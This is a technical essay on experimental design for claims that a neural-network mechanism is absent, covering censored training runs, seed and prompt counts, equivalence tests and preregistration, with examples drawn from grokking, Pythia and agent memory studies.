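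In Sahasrabudhe's table of variation between seeds, the spreads range from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%. But the table includes only conditions in which all three seeds made the jump within 50,000 steps. It leaves out conditions with a censored run, which are the closest to the boundary, where formation times are likely to be longest and may well vary most. A run that has not made the jump by 50,000 steps may also still do so later. The paper classifies one combination of task and learning rate as failing because at least one seed did not finish in time, yet it reports a waiting time of 68,350 steps for the same combination, so at least one run evidently made the jump after the limit.

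The rule that a setting fails if any seed fails also makes the result depend on the number of seeds. If each run has a 90% chance of finishing in time, three seeds all succeed 73% of the time and ten seeds only 35%, so a researcher who trained more seeds would find a narrower range of working settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) similarly counts a model size as grokking only if all ten seeds generalise later than they memorise, so the smallest size that passes will tend to rise as researchers add seeds.

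*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) deliberately selects runs by their outcome. For one task, it kept only the 24 of 508 runs that had a long plateau, a single clean rise and high final accuracy. This makes sense because the paper perturbs the runs thousands of times to see what drives the transition. But those 24 runs can't show how often or how soon a typical run generalises.

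Censoring matters most when a paper claims absence on the basis of unfinished runs. Kataria claims in the introduction that below a weight decay of about 1, generalisation is "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration". Kataria trained 384 configurations with one seed each, of which 28 diverged, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, and 59 did neither. Nearly all configurations with weight decay of at least 1 generalised, but fewer than 60% of those with weight decay of 0.1 did.

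Some of the 59 unfinished runs in Kataria's experiments may simply be slow. In the experiment with repeated seeds, all five runs of one configuration with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised, after about 13,100 steps on average. Kataria also fitted a formula for the time to generalise. In it, lowering weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes that time about 4.4 times as long, and reducing the training data from 97% to 30% of all sums makes it about 11 times as long. The formula probably understates these effects, because Kataria fitted it only to the 297 successful runs, which leaves out the slowest ones. A separate model that includes the unfinished runs gives the same direction for every effect.

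Under the formula, a network a quarter as wide takes about 45% longer to generalise, though this estimate rests on only three widths. If a researcher trains every size for the same number of steps, training is more likely to end before the smaller models generalise, and she may report that they lack a mechanism they were about to form.

The number of runs that count as having generalised also depends on the accuracy cut-off. Kataria counted 301 with a cut-off of 85% test accuracy and 287 with a cut-off of 99%, so 14 runs could count as either having or lacking the mechanism.

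### Longer training or more seeds

Suppose the researcher trains ten runs for 100,000 steps each and the mechanism forms in none of them. She has enough compute to add seeds or lengthen the runs, but not both, and the better choice depends on how formation times vary.

A researcher who trains ten seeds for 100,000 steps each might be stopping just before the mechanism usually forms. If formation times follow a bell curve with a mean of 110,000 steps and a standard deviation of 8% of the mean (8,800 steps), about 13% of runs form the mechanism before step 100,000, and all ten runs miss it 25% of the time. If she trains for 130,000 steps instead, about 99% of runs form it. She would need 22 runs of 100,000 steps for a 95% chance of at least one success, but a single run of 130,000 steps has a better chance and uses about a seventeenth of the training steps. If the mean were 130,000 steps and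 the standard deviation were still 8% of the mean, only one run in 500 would form the mechanism by step 100,000, and all ten would miss it 98% of the time.

Alternatively, formation might be a chance event that is equally likely at every step. The probability that a run of length t has not formed the mechanism is then e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average formation time. For n independent runs, the probability that all of them miss it is

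e^(−nt/τ)

Only the total number of steps, n × t, matters, so ten runs of 100,000 steps have the same chance of at least one success as one run of a million. To compare the two cases, suppose τ is 730,000 steps, which gives each run of 100,000 steps the same 13% chance of success as before.

| Training | Total steps | Every run misses, times clustered | Every run misses, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
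| 10 runs of 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 13 runs of 100,000 | 1,300,000 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 runs of 130,000 | 1,300,000 | almost never | 17% |
| 1 run of 130,000 | 130,000 | 1% | 84% |

The two cases give the same figures in the first two rows, so she can't tell from ten failures at 100,000 steps which case she is in. In both, extending the runs is at least as good as adding seeds. In a third possible case, the mechanism can no longer form after some point in training. In the network that Nguyen and Reddy studied, copying never forms if memorisation finishes first, and then only new seeds help. The failed seed on the physics task may be another example. Since she doesn't know which case applies, she needs several seeds and a training length well beyond the expected formation time.

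The spread in formation times between seeds gives some indication of whether longer training or more seeds would help more. If a mechanism were equally likely to form at any moment, the standard deviation of its formation time would equal the mean, a spread of 100%. The spread in modular arithmetic is only 8% to 20%, which suggests that longer training is usually the better remedy there. Sahasrabudhe reports 22% to 71% and attributes the variation to the model drifting at random on a nearly flat region of the loss until it reaches a downward slope. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a small group of runs formed the mechanism early, which makes extra seeds more useful than they would be if formation times followed a bell curve. If one run in 20 formed the mechanism unusually early, ten seeds would include at least one such run about 40% of the time.

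Kataria's model of the censored data estimates that a network that has not yet generalised has a nearly constant probability of doing so at each step, rising only mildly during training. This estimate is weak evidence about randomness between seeds of a single configuration, because the model pools hundreds of configurations. The variation it implies around the predicted time is about 72%, nine times the typical variation between seeds of one configuration, so most of it comes from differences between settings that the model fails to capture.

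To choose a training length in advance, she needs an estimate of the formation time. Truong and colleagues derive one for grokking from the shrinking of the weights. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the weights. After the network has memorised its training data, V falls roughly exponentially, and the network generalises at about the point where V reaches a threshold V*. The delay is approximately

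ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

where V_mem is the value of V at memorisation, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), λ is the weight decay and κ is a correction for the optimiser, about 0.25 for a one-layer transformer. For addition modulo 97, their values are roughly 11,900 for V_mem, 2,500 for V*, 0.001 for η and 1 for λ, which give a delay of about 3,100 steps. If λ is 0.1 and nothing else changes, the formula gives 31,000 steps, so a researcher who lowered the weight decay and still trained for 10,000 steps would probably find no general algorithm in any run. After calibrating the formula on one setting, they predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays with an average error of 17.7%. The error was 67% for addition modulo 53, so the prediction needs a generous margin.

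Truong and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how to make a null result on formation time convincing. At the moment of memorisation, they either froze the overall size of the weights or removed weight decay. None of the six altered runs generalised within 30,000 steps, while all three unaltered runs generalised within about 4,000. The unaltered runs are a positive control, and the altered runs had at least seven times as long to generalise. The team also measured how far the weights had turned from their direction at memorisation. Runs that generalised did so at around 47 degrees, but the altered runs stayed near 12, so they don't seem to have been about to generalise. However, three runs of each alteration are too few seeds to rule out that it merely makes generalising less likely.

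### From modular arithmetic to language models

Most of these numbers shouldn't be carried over to language models. In a typical grokking experiment, the network trains on the same few thousand examples at every step, so 150,000 steps can mean 150,000 passes through the data. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. They can't memorise all of it before they start to generalise, so the first stage of grokking is largely missing. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset is a closer match.

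The usual grokking recipe is also unusually sensitive to the seed. Hu and colleagues stabilised their modular-addition runs by adding normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, and using smaller batches. These changes also made the network converge about 30 times faster. Nearly all language models have normalisation layers and train on small batches, which may partly explain why induction heads start to form at such consistent points in training. But by the same argument, the point at which Pythia models learn to copy digits should vary less than researchers have found.

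The risk of stopping too early extends beyond grokking, because it doesn't depend on memorisation. Induction heads form at widely different times depending on batch size and context size, and a mechanism can form without a visible change in overall loss. Hu and colleagues examined the five BERT runs in MultiBERTs that have saved checkpoints. The average weight fell at first in two runs and rose in the other three, but all five ended at about the same value. Training loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five, so a researcher watching only the loss would have missed these differences.

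Extending a language model's training is harder than extending a run on modular arithmetic. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a planned run, and in both Kataria's and Truong's formulas a mechanism takes longer to form at a lower learning rate. A slow mechanism could therefore remain unformed even after many more steps from the final checkpoint at that low rate. Training 30% longer means planning a new run with a longer schedule, or restarting from an earlier checkpoint with the learning rate still high. If neither is feasible, the researcher can still use the saved checkpoints to see whether the mechanism was growing when training stopped. She should then limit her claim to the number of tokens and the learning-rate schedule used to train the model.

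## How many prompts and seeds a credible claim needs

Even when every run is long enough, a claim about a training recipe depends on two samples, the training runs and the prompts, and each adds its own error. Suppose the researcher trains S seeds and tests every run on the same P prompts. The variance of the overall average is

σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_interaction/(S × P)

σ_seed measures how much the runs' true averages differ, and σ_prompt measures how much the prompts differ in ways that all runs share. The interaction term captures variation from prompts that suit some runs better than others. The standard error is the square root of the total.

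Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between seeds and 50 points between prompts, with no interaction. Testing one seed on 1,000 prompts gives a mean with a variance of 100 + 2.5 and a standard error of 10.1 points. Testing ten seeds on the same 100 prompts also takes 1,000 measurements, but the variance is 10 + 25 and the standard error is 5.9 points.

| Seeds | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
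|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

If a researcher trains only one seed, the standard error is at least 10 points however many prompts she uses. Adding seeds reduces it, but not below 5 points if she tests them all on the same 100 prompts.

In language models the interaction between seed and prompt is probably large, since PolyPythias runs with similar scores got different questions right. If the whole 50-point scatter were interaction, ten seeds with 100 prompts would have a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5.9, because each run's prompt errors would be independent of the others'. The standard error for a single seed with 1,000 prompts would stay at 10.1.

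*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies the same formula to small reinforcement-learning agents that find and pick up a red ball on a grid. Random maps replace prompts, and a fourth term covers randomness in how an agent plays. The study compared a recurrent network, which has a memory, with a memory-free one over 30 seeds. If both networks play the same fixed maps, the difficulty of those maps cancels out of the comparison, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 11 seeds, while a 5-point gap takes 43. For a claim about new maps, the calculation must include the map term. The 64 test maps alone leave the memory-free network's average uncertain by about 7 points either way, so adding seeds could not reduce that uncertainty to 5 points.

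### Equivalence tests on a few runs

To test a recipe for equivalence, the researcher averages the effect over prompts within each run and treats each run's average as one observation. The 90% interval is the overall mean plus or minus t × s/√S, where s is the standard deviation of the run averages and S is the number of runs. The multiplier t replaces the 1.645 used for large samples and is larger when there are few runs, because s is then a poor estimate. It is 2.92 with three runs and 1.83 with ten.

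Suppose the runs' averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the equivalence bound is 2.5 points, and the true effect is zero.

| Runs | Half-width of the 90% interval, in seed standard deviations | Half-width in points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | about 13% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.4 | about 22% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.9 | about 53% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.2 | about 95% |

With three runs, the typical confidence interval is wider than the equivalence bound, so the test passes only when the runs happen to be unusually close together. Ten runs give ample power here because the bound is larger than the spread between seeds. If the bound were half the seed standard deviation, reaching 80% power would take about 36 runs.

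Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated how many runs an equivalence test would need in an experiment that Knopov had already published. The experiment compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. Their AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.01 failed (p = 0.33). Simulations calibrated to the spread of those runs gave the test about a 3% chance of passing. It needed 12 runs per method for 80% power, even if the two methods were exactly equal. The calculation could have shown before the experiment that two runs per method were too few to test equivalence.

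The calculation needs an estimate of s, which usually comes from a pilot. A three-run pilot estimates s poorly, because the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. In Knopov and Shvai's experiments, designs based on the pilot's estimate were often too small, and using an upper confidence bound on the variance substantially reduced the problem. With a five-run pilot, for example, the one-sided 80% upper bound on the standard deviation is about 1.6 times the measured value, which multiplies the number of runs needed by 2.4.

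Knopov and Shvai also point out that if all runs are tested on one set of items that happens to favour one method, the advantage doesn't shrink as runs are added or show up in the spread between runs. An interval computed from run averages therefore covers only new runs on the same prompts. To cover new prompts too, the researcher has to add the prompt term or resample both runs and prompts in a bootstrap.

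### When to count formations instead

The t interval assumes that the runs' averages roughly follow a bell curve. It can fail badly when a mechanism forms in some runs and not in others. Suppose the mechanism forms in 30% of runs, and switching it off in those runs lowers the score by 20 points. The average effect across all runs is 6 points, well outside a bound of 2.5. But with three runs, there is a 34% chance that none has the mechanism. Their averages then all lie close to zero, the interval is narrow, and the equivalence test passes. The researcher would wrongly declare equivalence about a third of the time, although the test is meant to limit this error to 5%. With ten runs, the error rate is about 3%.

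If some runs might form the mechanism and others might not, a researcher should classify each run and report how many formed it, along with the bound this count puts on the probability of formation. Each run then needs enough prompts to be classified reliably. Suppose a formed mechanism produces a 20-point effect, the cut-off is 10 points, and each prompt is scored right or wrong, with a standard deviation of 50 points. With 20 prompts, about 19% of runs are misclassified. With 100 prompts about 2% are, and with 400 almost none.

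Counting the runs that pass a cut-off loses information when the runs don't split cleanly, because the count ignores how far each run was from the cut-off. Reveron-Fonseca also gave each run a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire it takes 93 seeds, whereas detecting a 10-point difference in average success takes 11. Random variation in play caused about three-quarters of the differences in verdict between seeds. When the saved checkpoints played again with their weights unchanged, the verdict flipped for 8 of the 30 recurrent runs. Three replays per checkpoint would reduce the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46. A researcher who counts the runs in which a mechanism formed should therefore publish each run's score with the count and retest any run that falls near the cut-off.

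### Three seeds that hid a seed effect

A few runs can also agree by chance and make the seed look unimportant. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that save their answers as notes and consult those notes when they answer again, so that a false note can lead to more false notes. They ran five language models on each seed and measured the share of false notes at the end. The seed determined the topic and the planted false fact, so it was not a training seed, but the statistical problem is the same because several measurements share one random draw.

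| Source of variation | Share with 3 seeds | Share with 9 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Model | 94.4% | 14.2% |
| Remainder | 3.6% | 17.0% |

With three seeds, the choice of model seemed to explain nearly all the variation in results. With nine, the seed explained most of it, and with 53 it still explained 67.6%. All five models ended with mostly false notes on four of the nine seeds and with mostly clean notes on the other five. The first three seeds probably came from the same group, which would happen about one time in six if three seeds were drawn at random from these nine.

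Conclusions from the first three seeds did not hold when seven more were added. The model that had looked most resistant averaged 15% false notes on the first three seeds and 73% on the seven new ones. Because the five models shared each seed's topic, Chen and colleagues calculate that 45 runs carried only as much information as 12 independent ones. They conclude that they should have run more seeds instead of more models.

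Comparisons between conditions on the same seed were much more reliable, because the topic affected both conditions and its effect cancelled out. Using the same seed can also help when comparing training runs, for example two data mixtures trained from the same initial weights. It doesn't help when comparing models of different sizes, because their initial weights are unrelated.

For an outcome that is nearly yes-or-no, Chen and colleagues also give the number of seeds per model needed to distinguish two probabilities with 80% power. A gap of 40 percentage points takes 24 seeds, a gap of 30 takes 44, and a gap of 20 takes 98. The claim that a mechanism forms more often in the large model compares two such probabilities, so ten runs of each size can support it only if the gap is very large.

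### Three runs of one unchanged model

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether language models solve long puzzles better when the prompt encourages them to reason at greater length. Each puzzle asks for a series of swaps that puts a list in order. Across twelve models, this prompting raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. They report that an equivalence test with a bound of 5 points supported the absence of a meaningful gain.

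The test used three runs per condition, each labelled with a different seed. The seed had no effect because the models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The runs differed only because commercial servers and graphics processors do not reproduce their arithmetic exactly. The spread between runs shows how much results vary when the same model is rerun on the same puzzles. Reruns are the unit of replication for a claim about that sample of models and puzzles. A hundred more reruns would make the interval very narrow but add no new puzzles or models.

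Guo and colleagues say all this and call the equivalence result "suggestive". A much better test would have compared the outcomes with and without the encouragement on each of the roughly 3,500 puzzles. If the encouragement changed the outcome on one puzzle in ten and had no average effect, that many puzzles would support a bound of about 1.6 points. Guo and colleagues could not run this test because they had not saved a puzzle identifier with each score, so they could not match the outcomes from the two conditions.

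They are also uneasy about the bound, because 5 points is the smallest gain they expected from the rival explanation. But that figure is their threshold for a fine-tuning experiment. They expected the rival explanation to produce more than 10 points with the prompt that encourages length, so the bound is defensible and the main weakness is that they did only three runs. The problem with the fine-tuning experiment is that it tested only one model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ideal solutions, found a gain of 0.9 points, and took this as support for an "architectural ceiling". Such a ceiling would apply to every model with that architecture, and they list the single model as a limitation.

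### Minimum designs for the four claims

The table uses the running example, in which the effect varies by 12 points between prompts and the equivalence bound is 2.5 points.

| | Sample claim | Checkpoint claim | Recipe claim | Size claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The prompts named in the claim | About 200 independent prompts, or 400 if the true effect may be 1 point | Enough to classify each run, often 100 to 400 | As for a recipe |
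| Prompt clusters | Don't matter | One prompt per template, or at least 40 templates | As for a checkpoint | As for a checkpoint |
| Seeds | 1 | 1 | 10 to exclude a formation probability above 26%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% | At least 10 for each of at least three recipes |
| Training length | State the step | State the step | At least 30% beyond the latest expected formation time | The same, estimated for each size |
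| Bound | On the average and on the largest single effect | Half the known effect, or the smallest that matters | A cut-off for each run and a limit on the formation probability | The same for every recipe |
| Positive control | A case where the same code finds an effect | A model that has the mechanism, with an effect not much larger than the bound | A recipe that does form the mechanism | A larger model trained by each recipe |
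| Wording | "The average effect on these 40 prompts was 2 points" | "In this checkpoint, the average effect on prompts of this kind is below 2.5 points" | "None of 10 runs formed it within 100,000 steps, so we estimate that fewer than 26% of runs would" | "None of 30 runs under these three recipes formed it" |

A researcher can calculate how many prompts and seeds she needs once she has chosen the bound, the error rate, the power and the highest formation probability she will tolerate. Those inputs are judgements, as are the 40 templates, the 30% margin on training length, the three recipes and the choice of a control that is similar enough. Publishing the inputs is useful because anyone who disagrees with one can recalculate with another value.

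Three training recipes can't, on their own, support a claim about all ten-million-parameter models. They are not a random sample of the ways to train a model of that size, so finding the mechanism in none of them doesn't give a valid upper limit on how often it appears under other recipes. Unless there is a proof that such models can't have the mechanism, as there is for induction heads in one-layer models, the strongest claim she can justify is limited to the recipes she tried.

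Reveron-Fonseca has an example in which a claim about the training recipe was sound, but a claim that such a small network cannot do the task without memory would have been false. None of 30 runs of the memory-free network, which had 2,919 parameters, acquired the task, which puts the probability that a run does so below 10%. The network then received one extra input, the number of steps since the episode began, which brought it to 2,951 parameters, and all ten runs acquired the task. These runs trained for longer, but ten runs without the extra input also failed at the longer length. The original network had no information about elapsed time, which mattered because each episode ended after 32 steps and earlier success earned a larger reward, so another hundred seeds of the original recipe would also have failed.

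### When retraining costs too much

Hardly anyone can train a frontier model ten times, but claims of absence are usually about small models. The compute needed to train on each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so ten runs of a ten-million-parameter model take about a tenth as much compute as one run of a model a hundred times larger on the same number of tokens. One successful run of the large model is enough to show that its training recipe can form the mechanism. More runs are needed only to estimate how often it does.

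A better objection is that seeds often make little difference. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trains models with three seeds under each of 96 configurations and tests them on 34 grammatical phenomena. For each of the 3,264 combinations of configuration and phenomenon, it measures the gap between the best and worst seed on a learning score from 0 to 1, derived from accuracy. The median gap is 0.020 and the 90th percentile is 0.160, and the paper concludes that most conditions do not depend strongly on a single seed.

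That conclusion is justified for most conditions but is much weaker for any particular one. Suppose that in a tenth of the conditions, one run in ten behaves quite differently from the others. Three seeds would include both kinds of run only 27% of the time, so the disagreement would appear in under 3% of all conditions and would not affect the median or the 90th percentile. The learning score also compresses differences close to chance, where a weak mechanism would first appear. Evidence like this is a good reason to use few seeds when surveying many phenomena, but not when claiming that one named mechanism never forms.

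If she can't retrain her own model, several substitutes cost less.

| Substitute | What changes between models | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Public suites with many seeds | Initial weights and data order | The researcher's own recipe, and larger sizes |
| Smaller models, retrained | Everything that the seed controls | The size that the claim is about |
| Resetting some layers and retraining | The reset layers and the data order | Variation in the layers that she kept |
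| Fine-tuning with several seeds | Data order and any newly added weights | Whether pretraining would form the mechanism |
| Models from different developers | Almost everything at once | How often any one recipe forms the mechanism |

Public model suites provide the most evidence for the compute used. Trott analysed 36 Pythia runs, at 16 checkpoints each, on a laptop. Researchers can also use a suite to learn how training length should vary with model size. In the Pythia models, the attention heads that attend to the previous token formed earlier and more steeply as size increased, so comparing all sizes at the same early training step puts the small models at a disadvantage.

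Smaller models are useful for testing whether a mechanism forms either fully or not at all, because a researcher can train dozens of them. Extrapolating the probability of formation to a larger model is risky, since in Zhao and colleagues' counting task it first fell and then rose as they added attention heads. Resetting only some layers, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, leaves the other layers identical in every copy, and the mechanism may depend on them.

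Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds measures variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its seeds change the starting values of some added weights and the order of the data. Even so, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the finite test set, which is the one that error bars usually show. If the two variances add, the usual error bar is too short by a factor of about 1.7, which is a good reason to repeat fine-tuning experiments. However, every fine-tuned copy begins with the same pretrained weights, so if pretraining happened not to form a mechanism, all the copies start without it.

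Models from different developers are most useful for refuting a claim that models of a certain size lack a mechanism, because one model that has it is enough. If six such models all lack it, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of such models that have the mechanism. That limit assumes independent draws, but developers often use similar architectures and web text, so the six models may provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

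### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration, writing down the plan before seeing the results, is very important for claims of absence because small later choices can turn an undecided result into a pass. A researcher can widen the bound, drop the one run that formed the mechanism because its loss curve looked odd, or add runs one at a time and stop as soon as the equivalence test passes. Stopping this way raises the error rate above 5% because it gives the test several chances to pass. The plan should fix the bound, the components, the number and length of the runs, the rule for excluding a run, and the score that the positive control must reach before a null result counts.

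Reveron-Fonseca decided in advance to count the recurrent network's advantage as an effect of memory only if it beat a memory-free network by at least 15 points. Against a memory-free network of the same size that also received the time, the recurrent network won by 3.3 points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after correction), and without the 15-point rule it could easily have become the paper's evidence for memory. The paper instead records the hypothesis as not supported. The study also kept 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was fixed, and labelled the comparisons added later as exploratory.

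Chen and colleagues publish the date they fixed each set of criteria and keep amendments beside the originals. They predicted that false notes would take over in fewer than half of the runs with two larger commercial models. This happened in 85% of them, and they report that the prediction was wrong. Of the 87 claims they graded, 37 ended as failed, withdrawn or otherwise qualified. Fixing criteria in advance does not give an experiment more statistical power, though, and they learned little when they tested such criteria on three seeds.

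### When only one checkpoint exists

A researcher who has only one model and no prospect of another can still make a strong claim about that checkpoint, with hundreds of prompts, a fixed bound, a positive control and a joint test of all the suspected components. She has to word the claim so that it covers only "this checkpoint", because "Ten-million-parameter models do not develop this mechanism" also covers runs that nobody has trained. This applies to the title and abstract as well as the methods section, since many readers go no further than the abstract.

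A researcher who followed the design for a checkpoint claim might write: "In the final checkpoint of our one training run (100,000 steps), switching off these six heads together lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.3 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 1.0. We set the equivalence bound at 2.5 points beforehand. We did not train other seeds." If the interval had been too wide to show equivalence, she could keep the wording but report the exclusion bound instead of the verdict.

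Trott lists several respects in which a finding might carry over from one model to another, including what a component does, where it sits and when in training it forms. Researchers can defend a claim more easily if they say which of these they tested. "No head in this checkpoint attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token" describes a function that others can check in any model, whereas "Layer 3 has no such head" depends on position, which varied between seeds in the Pythia models.

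She can also make her single run useful to others by publishing the recipe, prompts and scoring code. If another group trains nine more seeds, her run and theirs form one count of ten. This works only if both groups decide to publish before they know the outcome, because leaving out some of the runs would bias the pooled count.
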